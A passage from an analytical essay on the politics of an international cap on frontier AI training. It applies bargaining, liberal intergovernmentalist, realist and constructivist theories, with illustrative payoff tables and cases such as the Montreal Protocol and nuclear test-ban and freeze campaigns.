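| Equal alarm in A and B | 2 | −3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Alarm in A, but its legislature rejects anything below 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

A public that is eager for a deal can therefore weaken its own negotiator. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig give the example of de Gaulle, who tried to convince Germany that France would leave the European Community unless it got a common farm policy. French farmers wanted that policy so much that they rebelled against the threat, and he backed down.

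The terms depend on the difference in alarm between the two sides. If B's public becomes as frightened as A's, the original division returns. The United States may be at a disadvantage because Chinese officials can read American polls and election results, while Americans have much less evidence of how worried people in China are.

A deal on worse terms can still be worth more to A. Before the alarm, the agreement left A 1.5 better off than no agreement, and afterwards it leaves A 3.5 better off. Alarm also makes an agreement more likely, as it did in the training cap example. Campaigners who care more about getting a cap than about its exact terms should accept this trade.

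Schelling's conjecture that pressure at home can strengthen a negotiator is consistent with the Nash example, because it concerns people who would refuse a deal rather than people who badly want one. In both, the side that can more believably walk away is stronger. The last row of the table combines the two. If A's legislature will reject anything below 7, B does best to offer 7, because it then gets 3 instead of 1. But B must believe that A's legislators would leave their country with 2 rather than accept 5.5, and frightened voters make that hard to believe. A public could help its negotiator only if it feared a weak deal about as much as it feared the race.

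### Holding governments to the bargain

Once governments have divided the gains, each has to worry that the others will break their word. In Moravcsik's third stage, they create institutions to deal with this, and how strong those institutions need to be depends on the incentive to cheat. If every government would follow a common rule once it existed, they mainly need a place to agree on it and exchange information. If each would gain by cheating while the others complied, they need monitoring and enforcement, and may hand some decisions to an outside body.

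France and Germany both put such calculations ahead of their general attitudes to Europe. De Gaulle disliked supranational institutions but insisted on central financing for farm policy, which would stop Germany from backing out later. Germany's government, though supposedly more federalist, resisted majority voting on farm prices because other states might have outvoted it and lowered the prices.

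For frontier AI, common methods of safety testing would need only light institutions. A training cap would need much stronger ones, because a state that secretly exceeded it could get ahead of those that complied. Moravcsik has since conceded that he used to exaggerate how often governments must hand power to international bodies, and that informal rules and commitments in domestic law can also work. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig argue that an agreement is most secure when domestic interests and institutions adapt to it. A cap would be harder to abandon if some companies came to profit from it, for example by selling equipment to check compliance.

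### Who would gain and lose from a training cap

The table applies the theory's first stage to a cap that covers both the United States and China. It lists what each group would have at stake, which may differ from what the group has asked for.

| Group | Possible gains | Possible losses | Ability to organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Lower training costs, and less competition if the cap is loose | The next model and the income from it | Very high |
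| Chip makers | Sales of chips with built-in monitoring | Sales for the largest training runs | Very high |
| Cloud firms | More room to run existing models for customers | Income from training, and privacy in their data centres | Very high |
| Defence ministries | A limit on the rival's models | Stronger models for their own use | Already inside the government |
| Workers | More time to adapt if models threaten their jobs | Better tools, and jobs building data centres | High in unionised occupations, low elsewhere |
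| General public | Less risk of a disaster | Better or cheaper services | Low |
| States that import AI | A smaller gap with the leading countries | Later access to stronger models | They negotiate for themselves |

The largest and most certain losses from international rules on frontier AI fall on a few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that such rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest firms. These firms can pay for lobbyists and election campaigns, and they have already spent heavily on data centres. Moravcsik expects people to defend existing investments harder than they pursue new gains, so owners who built for very large training runs should strongly oppose a cap on those runs. The public would gain a lower chance of a harm that may never happen, and it is difficult to organise people around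 that.

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that large technology companies lobby so effectively that it amounts to regulatory capture. She adds that states such as the United States may treat these companies as strategic assets. If so, developers and defence officials would often oppose a cap together, and it would be hard to tell which had persuaded the government.

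Who opposes the cap depends on its level, though. All the leading developers would oppose a cap below the size of existing models. A cap slightly above what they already plan to train would barely constrain them and could shut out challengers. French and German farmers reached a similar accommodation on farm policy in the 1960s, which Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig describe as collusion at the expense of consumers, taxpayers and foreign producers. By analogy, the cap most likely to win organised support is a loose one that shields the leading companies from competition but gives the public very little protection.

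The theory also predicts less when people are unsure what a policy will do. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig limit its scope to issues where groups know fairly well what they could gain or lose, such as farm prices. A cap's costs to developers are clear, but how much it would reduce the risk of disaster is very uncertain, and some developers have themselves called for slower development. Under the theory, leaders therefore have considerable freedom.

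### Chips and computing power as bargaining strength

A state with many advanced chips expects to do well without a cap, so it has a high no-agreement value and can hold out for better terms. A state that can stop others from getting chips can also lower their no-agreement values. Suppose that, in the example before the alarm, A's refusal to sell chips cuts B's no-agreement value from 1 to −1. A then receives 8.5 instead of 7.5.

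Few countries have this leverage because few companies make what frontier developers need. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each type of equipment and material on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes allowing only countries with certified safety rules to import advanced chips, which would make access to them a reward for joining.

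Moravcsik says a small country may have more bargaining power when it has little to gain from a deal or when powerful groups at home could veto it. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. If a cap depended on tracking chips, the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could ask for something in return for their help. States that import their chips and have no leading developers would have the least to offer, even if they wanted a cap the most.

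Export controls may give the United States less bargaining power the longer it uses them. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which has given Chinese firms and officials more reason to make their own. Bayer doubts that computing power is a reliable bottleneck and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that rivals can build or copy what they need. She accepts, however, that controls on chips or on frontier training could have some effect. The restrictions also cost American chip makers sales, so the government's bargaining power comes partly at the expense of one of the country's best-organised interest groups.

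### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Much like a cap on AI training, a limit on CFCs would cost a few companies a lot and benefit everyone else a little. A simple reading of Olson would predict that the companies would block the limit.

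DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and opposed regulation for more than a decade. American consumers turned against spray cans in the mid-1970s, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. By the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, DuPont had largely stopped working on substitutes. Then an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the Environmental Protection Agency, which agreed in a settlement to decide by 1987 whether to regulate further. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit.

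Moravcsik's first stage explains this change quite well. If the American government was likely to restrict CFCs anyway, DuPont was better off with a treaty that also bound its European competitors. DuPont was well placed to make substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments limited CFCs. It could also afford the change, because CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue.

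The second and third stages fit as well. The United States wanted to phase out almost all CFCs, while the European Community, whose producers exported a lot, wanted little more than a freeze. Members of Congress had proposed blocking imports from countries that did not act, which made having no treaty less attractive to Europeans. Negotiators settled on a freeze followed by a 50 per cent cut by the end of the 1990s. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, so that producers could not escape the limits by moving. The Senate approved the treaty in March 1988 by 83 to 0.

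But the treaty went further than DuPont had asked. In 1986 the company supported a limit on the growth of CFCs, and in early March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs only later that month, after an international scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over much of the world. DuPont's support made the treaty easier to reach but did not determine how strict it was.

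The public also mattered more than an account centred on producers suggests. Consumers, campaigners and a lawsuit had made American regulation likely, which gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty. In terms of the Nash example, this pressure worsened the outcome DuPont could expect without an agreement.

Campaigners for a training cap might therefore benefit from seeking strict domestic rules first. Developers that face costly rules in one large market, perhaps under the EU AI Act, would have a reason to want similar rules for their foreign rivals. But these developers could also try to get the rules repealed, which is usually easier than negotiating a treaty. President Biden's requirement to report large training runs, for example, was revoked after less than fifteen months.

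DuPont, however, could sell substitutes for CFCs, and AI developers may have no comparable product. The closest equivalent is an algorithm that achieves the same capability with less compute. A developer that had one might welcome a cap on compute, but the cap would then do less to limit its models' capabilities.

### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

Many scholars of the EU think Moravcsik understates the influence of international officials. He and Schimmelfennig reply that scholars have often mistaken involvement for influence. The European Commission took part throughout the talks on farm policy, but the governments adopted more or less the opposite of what it wanted. Moravcsik allows one partial exception among the major decisions before 1992, the Single European Act of 1986. It covered so many fields that national ministries struggled to coordinate their proposals, which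 gave officials in Brussels a chance to influence the outcome.

This reply assumes that governments know about as much as the others involved. That was plausible for farm prices, but frontier AI developers know far more about their models than most governments do. Governments might well keep control over international officials and still depend on the companies they were trying to limit.

Other critics, the historical institutionalists, accept that governments bargain rationally but say that agreements then develop in ways nobody intended. For example, the European Court of Justice established in the 1960s and 1970s that European law overrides national law, which governments had not expected and at first did not want. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig answer that governments create institutions precisely because they cannot foresee everything, so surprises are part of the theory. They argue that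 the test is whether surprises have moved integration far from its intended course without governments' consent, and find that this has rarely happened.

That is a fair test, but it may be too demanding to catch changes that matter. The Montreal Protocol led companies to replace CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments had to agree to limit those too. They stayed in control throughout, but took almost thirty years to deal with a side effect of their own agreement. A training cap that pushed developers towards more efficient algorithms could have a side effect that appeared much sooner.

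Britain's departure from the EU is harder for Moravcsik to explain. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argue that national identity now drives European politics more than the practical interests he emphasises. Kleine and Pollack note that, on his theory, British voters should have chosen to stay, because leaving was likely to hurt many of those who voted for it. Moravcsik replied in 2018 that policy would change little in substance, and that Britain would probably remain, in practice, in the EU's common market for goods. At the end of 2020 Great Britain left the single market and the customs union, and only Northern Ireland kept to EU rules on goods. Voters moved by identity got a large and costly change of policy, over the objections of much of British business. A public that came to see AI as a threat to its way of life might likewise get costly policy changes over the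 objections of AI developers.

It is also uncertain how well the theory works outside the EU, whose members trade heavily with one another and do not expect to fight each other. In his 1997 article, Moravcsik claims that it also applies to dictatorships and to questions of security. He points to wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Chechnya, in which the weaker side cared more about the outcome and did better than its resources would suggest. Hopmann studied the East–West talks that produced the Helsinki Accords and found qualified support for the idea that influence over the text depended on how much each state would lose if talks failed and what resources it could use to press the others. The second factor is closer to the power politics that Moravcsik wanted to give less weight.

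A deeper problem for frontier AI is that Moravcsik's definition of preferences excludes anything a state wants only because of what its rivals are doing. If a government arms because an adversary has armed, he treats this as a change of strategy and leaves it to theories of power politics. His theory can explain why American officials would reject a training cap to protect developers' profits, but if they rejected it because they expected China to cheat, the main cause would be the rivalry between the two states.

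## The third view: leaders and security rivalry decide, and opinion follows

Realist scholars of international relations think that rivalry between states, the motive Moravcsik sets aside, usually outweighs the others. No world government can protect a country that keeps a promise from one that breaks it. If officials in Washington or Beijing fear that the other side would use a lead in AI against them, they will not bind themselves to an agreement, whatever their public wants. Research on public opinion adds another reason to discount voters. Most people know little about foreign policy and take their views on it from leaders they trust, so opinion would mostly follow what leaders have already decided.

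### Why a rival's gains matter

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put the realist argument into a formula. A state values an agreement at

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds its partner gaining more. k is low between friends and high between possible enemies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training cap is worth 3 to each of two states if both obey it, but if one cheats, it gains 6 and the other loses 4. Let k be the weight a state puts on how much more its rival gains than it does. If both obey, their gains are equal, so both want the cap whatever the value of k. A state with k = 0 can accept the cap if it thinks the chance of its rival cheating is below 43 per cent. With k = 1, being cheated is worth −14 (the loss of 4 plus the gap of 10), so the chance must be below 18 per cent.

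If voters become more worried about AI, so that a cap everyone obeys is worth 5 to each state, the limit at k = 1 rises to 26 per cent. Opinion therefore matters a little even in this model. But a government that puts the chance of cheating at 50 per cent will still refuse, and its voters know even less than it does about what happens in the other country's data centres.

Rivals have still signed many arms agreements. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, lists fifteen major ones that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have signed since 1945, and American legislators approved thirteen of them. Many of these agreements limited things that satellites could photograph or seismographs could detect. Realism is more convincing when it explains which limits rivals will accept than when it predicts that they will accept none.

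### Treaties that come before the need for them

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, applies similar reasoning to AI and concludes that agreements designed before very powerful systems arrive are nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its own companies by law, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It does want other things from them, such as factories, military bases and help with export controls, but these have little to do with safety rules. Verification would give outsiders access to secrets that both great powers increasingly guard, and smaller countries lack both the leverage and the expertise to push either power into accepting it.

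Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites the response to a Biden-era plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced American chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the EU's members between two tiers. He argues that their leaders would have bargained furiously over their places if they had thought chips were vital, but they did not.

The last obstacle is that political priorities change while an agreement is being negotiated. The EU AI Act began as a technical law about a marginal product. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, reopened settled compromises and almost let the law fail. Leicht expects the same to happen several times during treaty talks. Negotiators who start with deepfakes and copyright will find that their leaders now care about jobs or weapons.

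He therefore expects governments to act only after AI has caused trouble, through narrow agreements that leaders make in a crisis. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a race to build battleships, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. He admits that leaders in a hurry can do great harm, as they did at Versailles in 1919, and wants experts to prepare short proposals that a summit could adopt overnight.

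The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is about as narrow as he would predict. His naval example supports his view less well. Before the Washington conference, American churches and women's groups campaigned for disarmament, and in 1921 the Senate asked the president, without a dissenting vote, to open naval talks. The cost of the race mattered a great deal, but so did domestic opposition to paying it. Another weakness of crisis diplomacy is that its agreements may not last. President Obama made the Iran deal as a political commitment, without a treaty vote in the Senate, and President Trump left it in 2018.

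Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, doubts that governments will keep the leverage a global agreement would need. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he accepts that export controls on chips have worked reasonably well so far. But he thinks rivals will inevitably respond by building their own chip industry, and that the controls will then stop working as a tool of foreign policy. He also estimates that algorithms are improving so fast that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. He would rather let developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies, in return for protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models.

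Ball's plan would not restrain a foreign developer. He thinks international governance has shortcomings during the transition to advanced AI, but he does not treat it as worthless. His point about chips is quite pessimistic when combined with Leicht's argument. Leicht expects governments to negotiate only after something has gone wrong, and by then the chips that could have made a cap enforceable may be available from several countries.

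### Where people get their views

The standard account of how leaders shape opinion comes from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Following politics takes time, so most people adopt the position of politicians they already trust. If the parties agree, well-informed people of all kinds move towards the government's policy, but if they disagree, people follow their own side. Adam Berinsky extended this to wars. When he asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in South Korea, partisan cues affected their support, but information about casualties had no statistically significant effect.

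Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, suspected that such results depend on the issue. They ran nine similar survey experiments on subjects including climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. In each, respondents read a view that many experts held, which the researchers attributed to an expert with no party, a Republican expert or a Democratic one. Any messenger, even an expert from the other party, could persuade people on issues where many did not yet share the experts' view but the parties were not far apart. On issues that had already split the public along party lines, people resisted the experts with no party, and the messages divided them further.

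Timing therefore matters for anyone campaigning for a training cap. As long as most people have no settled view of one, scientists could persuade supporters of both parties. If the two parties' leaders take opposite sides, scientists will probably lose much of that power, though other messengers might keep some of it. *Armies and Influence* (Jost 2023) reports two experiments in which Americans deferred to people with relevant experience, especially in institutions they trusted, even when the institution had little to do with the subject. A retired general might therefore be better at persuading people to support a cap than a computer scientist.

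People who do have a view on a treaty may not care enough to act on it. In a Pew survey taken just before the Senate voted on New START, a 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. A senator could have voted against it without worrying much about the next election.

### Why hawks find approval easier

If voters follow leaders, it matters which leader is asking. President Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, visited China in 1972 and was praised for it, which led to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the idea on 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary president facing a tense dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027. The researchers described him at random as a hawk or a dove. In some versions he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises, and in others he changed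 nothing.

Withdrawing raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. Respondents were more confident that the policy served the country when a hawk chose it, and they saw the hawk as more moderate for doing so. When China responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular, but the dove still lost support. However, the experiment measured approval of a one-sided gesture, and a dove might lose less support over a treaty that also bound China.

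Kreps and colleagues studied ratification itself, using a formal model and four nuclear agreements. In the model, a politician values a level of military spending at

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

The country spends a share m of its national resources on its military, and its rival spends r. The remaining 1 − m goes to other things. The fraction is the country's share of some international prize, such as influence, and g is how much the politician cares about that prize, which is a lot for hawks.

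Under a hypothetical treaty, two rivals each cut military spending from 25 to 10 per cent of their resources. A rival that cheats keeps spending 25 per cent. The values of g are invented.

| | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Hawkish president | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.33 |

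The dove would sign even if he knew that the rival would cheat, because he wants to spend less on the military. The hawk would sign only if he expected the rival to comply. Presidents see intelligence that most senators do not, so the hawk's signature gives the senator evidence that the rival will comply. If a dove brings her the treaty, she has to rely on her own guess, and she should approve it only if she thinks the rival is more than 30 per cent likely to comply.

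A dovish president can get around this by winning over a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than the others. That senator will usually want something in return, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. Other senators can still trust the endorsement because they can see what the president gave for it, and an expert who knew the deal was unsafe would have demanded much more.

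| Agreement | President | Main concessions at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon | Submarines and bombers he wanted anyway | Senate 88–2, House 329–7 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence spending growth of about 4 per cent, after he had asked for 3 | Withdrawn in 1980 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost none | No senator voted against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | Senate 71–26 |

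Carter nearly won the endorsement of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whom several colleagues followed on defence. Nunn asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent and was leaning towards support. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, no increase in spending could persuade senators that the treaty was safe. Obama mainly sought the endorsement of the Republican Jon Kyl, who treated the money for modernisation as a starting point and still withdrew his support, so Obama had to find another endorser.

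Four cases are too few to settle the question, and Kreps and colleagues concede that hawkishness and party loyalty look the same in practice. Both dovish presidents were Democrats who needed Republican votes. Bush faced Democrats who thought his treaty was weak but preferred it to no treaty. Perhaps Republicans are more opposed to Democratic presidents than Democrats are to arms control.

A president known for wanting to win the AI race could probably get a training cap approved more easily than one known for wanting to slow AI down. President Trump would have less trouble convincing sceptical senators than President Biden would have had. A more cautious president would have to offer senators something in return, perhaps money for military AI or tighter controls on selling chips to China. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the defence spending that Carter and Obama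 offered senators, but China might well object if the American armed forces trained large models outside the cap, because those models could do much of what the models ruled out by the cap would have done.

The premium could also be higher for a cap on frontier AI than for arms control, which involves few interest groups. Kreps and colleagues note that trade agreements involve many more groups, each of which may want something. A cap on frontier AI would probably involve many groups too.

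China's leaders do not need to convince voters to accept a deal. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks are better placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies. The officials who can remove an autocrat usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves, so what counts is how much he wants one. Goldfien finds this pairing of a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove in Reagan and Gorbachev, who ended the Cold War, and in Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Both cases were successes, so we can't infer from them how often the same pairing has failed. The theory suggests that campaigners for an AI agreement should hope for an American president who distrusts China and a Chinese leader who is eager for a deal.

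### Opinion that forms from below

The claim that opinion follows leaders is hard to reconcile with cases in which leaders agree but the public is divided. In July 2014, during fighting between Israel and Hamas in Gaza, leading politicians in both American parties backed Israel, and the Senate unanimously blamed Hamas. On Zaller's account, Democrats and Republicans should both have come to share their leaders' view. But in a Gallup poll that month, 65 per cent of Republicans called Israel's actions justified, while Democrats called them unjustified by 47 per cent to 31.

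In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017) argue that even people who lack information have principles. People start from their core beliefs, then look to one another as well as to politicians. In their five survey experiments between 2014 and 2016, cues from social peers influenced opinion at least as strongly as cues from political elites.

People could plausibly form views on AI in this way, because many of them use it at work and talk to colleagues who do. If a politician told them that AI was harmless, or that it was about to kill everyone, they could judge the claim against their own experience. They have much less experience of missile warheads. But opinions that people form independently do not necessarily influence policy. In 2014, for example, American policy towards Israel did not follow the views of the Democrats who disagreed with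 it.

Leaders who want to follow opinion may also misjudge it. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If they make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate support for an international agreement and blame voters for their own caution.

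### Fallout and the test ban

Nuclear arms control is a harder test, because large protest movements twice demanded limits that the American government did not at first want. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and a member of the crew later died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear testing, in milk and children's teeth. Campaigns against testing spread through Japan, Britain and the United States.

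Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives it much of the credit for the limits on nuclear testing that followed. He quotes President Eisenhower saying in 1958 that world opinion did more than the new thermonuclear weapons to oblige the United States to follow certain policies. Later that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, but the pause lasted only until 1961. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the campaign group SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In 1963 he helped the White House campaign for ratification of the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

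The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf explains in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) how protest can move a government towards talks even when protesters cannot dictate the terms. Protest can make leaders worry about elections, strengthen the officials and legislators who already favour cooperation, or supply ideas that people inside the government take up.

Other historians give leaders the main role. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the test ban as part of a wider settlement in Europe under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. Kennedy also hoped to hold back China's nuclear programme. Hardly anyone had marched for either aim. Voters had not forced leaders to agree a ban either, since Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests in the 1956 election and lost heavily. Kennedy and Khrushchev began to negotiate seriously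 only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened them both.

The content of the treaty suggests that each side is partly right. Public fear helps explain why it banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which spread fallout. Rivalry explains why it still allowed tests underground. A full ban would have required inspections, and the Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviets would accept three at most.

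The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy secured that margin by promising the military a vigorous programme of underground tests. Kreps and colleagues consider the endorsement of the hawkish senator Henry Jackson crucial. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after the treaty. Fallout declined, and so did the protests. If an AI accident led to similar protests, governments might ban whatever had caused the visible harm and let developers keep training larger models.

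### The nuclear freeze and Reagan

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied in New York, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives endorsed a version in May 1983, but the Senate did not.

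President Reagan consistently opposed the nuclear freeze, and in 1984 he won forty-nine states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. This is one of the best examples of the third view, because most Americans told pollsters they wanted a freeze, but that did little to change how they voted.

Wittner nevertheless thinks that protest changed Reagan's policy. In November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, Reagan proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, though some of the officials behind the offer expected Moscow to refuse it. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that the White House saw the freeze movement as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Several members of Congress did make their votes for the MX missile depend on a more flexible position in arms talks, which is the second of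 Knopf's routes. In effect, Reagan was making concessions on arms control to get his weapons.

Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) credits Reagan, who had privately hated nuclear weapons for decades. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that he became more conciliatory in January 1984 because he had come to fear an accidental war. Goldfien adds that Gorbachev's eagerness for a deal mattered at least as much as Reagan's credibility at home. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled Reagan suggesting in October 1983 that, if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. That suggestion is consistent with both Wittner's view that Reagan was responding to protest and Lettow's view that he was acting on a long-held conviction.

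The timing helps to separate their claims. Reagan made his first offers in 1981 and 1982, when the protests were near their height and Gorbachev was not yet in power. In December 1987, after the freeze movement had faded, he and Gorbachev signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate approved 93 to 5. Protest is therefore a fairly good explanation of why Reagan started negotiating, but a poor one of why he succeeded. The offer he had made partly to calm the protesters became the basis of the treaty once a Soviet leader was willing to accept it.

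Leaders made the decisive choices in both cases, but their aims changed. Reagan began his presidency as a hard-liner and ended it as a strong supporter of arms control, and a theory that takes leaders' aims as given cannot explain that change.

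## The fourth view: state interests change while states bargain

Talks on a training cap would probably last years. In the meantime, developers would release new models, elections would replace some of the negotiators, and others might come to want something new, as Reagan did. Scholars who take the fourth view think that events and the talks themselves help shape a government's interests, so nobody can predict the final agreement from what each side wanted at the start.

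### What the other accounts hold fixed

The senators in the training cap example had different ideal caps, but none changed her mind because of the talks. Putnam did allow foreign pressure to change a few people's minds at home, but only as an addition to a model that otherwise takes preferences as given. The Nash example assumes that values stay fixed while the two states bargain. Moravcsik defines preferences as the "fundamental social purposes" behind a government's strategy. In his account, groups at home form these purposes before the diplomats meet.

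Theories that explain what states do by the distribution of power also have to assume constant preferences, a critics' point that Guzzini (1993) accepts. To show that fear of rivals makes states arm, for example, a scholar has to assume that the states wanted the same thing, perhaps survival, before and after they armed. Otherwise a change in aims could explain the arming just as well.

Lake and Powell (1999), in *A Strategic-Choice Approach*, defend the assumption as a bet that it works for many issues over short periods. They treat what people want as fixed for a single "round" of interaction and change one feature of the situation at a time to see what follows. They accept that the result of one round can alter the next. The bet is safest when the rounds are short. A summit may last two days, but more than seven years passed between the Kyoto Protocol's adoption and its entry into force.

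### Critics who say that interests move

Constructivists argue that states form their interests by dealing with one another. Alexander Wendt made the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992). He argued, against the realists, that the lack of a world government does not determine whom a state fears. American officials worried about Soviet missiles and hardly at all about British ones, although both could have destroyed American cities. States learn to see each other as enemies or friends through a long history of gestures and responses. Wendt thought new gestures could undo this learning. He pointed to Gorbachev, who made concessions before the West matched them, which made it harder for Western leaders to keep treating the Soviet Union as an enemy.

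If Wendt is right, an exchange of incident reports between Washington and Beijing could matter more than its content suggests. Officials who spend years warning each other about runaway models might start to regard the models as the main danger. Or they might accuse each other of hiding incidents and trust each other less. Wendt's theory allows either result and is little help in predicting which.

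Joseph Nye, writing about American and Soviet nuclear policy in 1987, distinguished two ways leaders learn from experience. In simple learning they find a better way to reach the same goal, while in complex learning they discover that their goals conflict and change their priorities. A president who finds out that inspectors can check a data centre without seeing its secrets has done simple learning. It would be complex learning if he concluded that he could not both win the AI race and keep control of the models, and then decided which he wanted more. Experts may help leaders learn. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, cites Emanuel Adler, who traced what American governments wanted from arms control to a community of specialists.

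Oran Young, who studied environmental agreements, made a different criticism in a 1989 article: some models assume that negotiators know all the possible agreements and what each is worth to them. Real negotiators often cannot tell how a rule will affect their country over ten or twenty years. Young called this a veil of uncertainty, a phrase from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. He thought it made agreement easier, because negotiators who do not know which side of a rule they will end up on have a reason to choose a fair one. He also thought outside shocks helped. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt treaties on warning and helping one another in nuclear accidents.

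Young's argument implies that governments should negotiate over AI early, before they know who would gain. Leicht, by contrast, expects early treaties to fail because governments do not yet know what they need. Governments may already have a fairly good idea of who would gain from frontier AI, because American companies lead. Officials who expect to stay ahead have little reason to want a rule that is fair to whoever comes second. But neither the United States nor its closest rival knows whether its companies could control what they built, so Young's argument still applies to that question.

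### Whether the goal changed or only the belief

Defenders of fixed preferences can reasonably reply that a government may drop its opposition to a cap because it has learned that racing is dangerous, while its ranking of the possible outcomes stays the same. Similarly, a driver who hears about an accident may take a different road to the same destination. Powell separates preferences over outcomes from preferences over actions. In a 1999 chapter, Jeffry Frieden similarly distinguished preferences from the strategies people use to pursue them.

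According to Lake and Powell, Frieden thought that scholars had caused a lot of confusion by blurring this line. He said a scholar can establish what a state wants by assuming it, observing it or deducing it from a theory, and he usually favoured deduction. Observation is risky because a government that refuses a cap may want unlimited models, or it may want a cap and expect its rival to cheat.

Lake and Powell add that game theorists can now model the beliefs too. In early models, each side knew what the other wanted. In later ones, each side assigns probabilities to what the other wants and revises them by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence.

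### A race with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how a change of belief can change policy. Two states each choose whether to race for more powerful AI or to hold back. A state that races alone wins a prize worth 10. If both race, each expects half the prize. If both hold back, each gets 6. Any race brings a probability p of a disaster in which both states lose 90 and nobody gets a prize, and that probability is the same whether one state races or both do. A state that holds back alone gets no prize but still suffers the disaster. The expected payoffs to a state are:

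- It races alone: 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p
- Both hold back: 6
- Both race: 5(1 − p) − 90p = 5 − 95p
- It holds back alone: −90p

Racing alone beats mutual restraint only if 10 − 100p is more than 6, so p must be below 4 per cent.

| Outcome for one state | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 8 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| It holds back alone | −1.8 | −4.5 |

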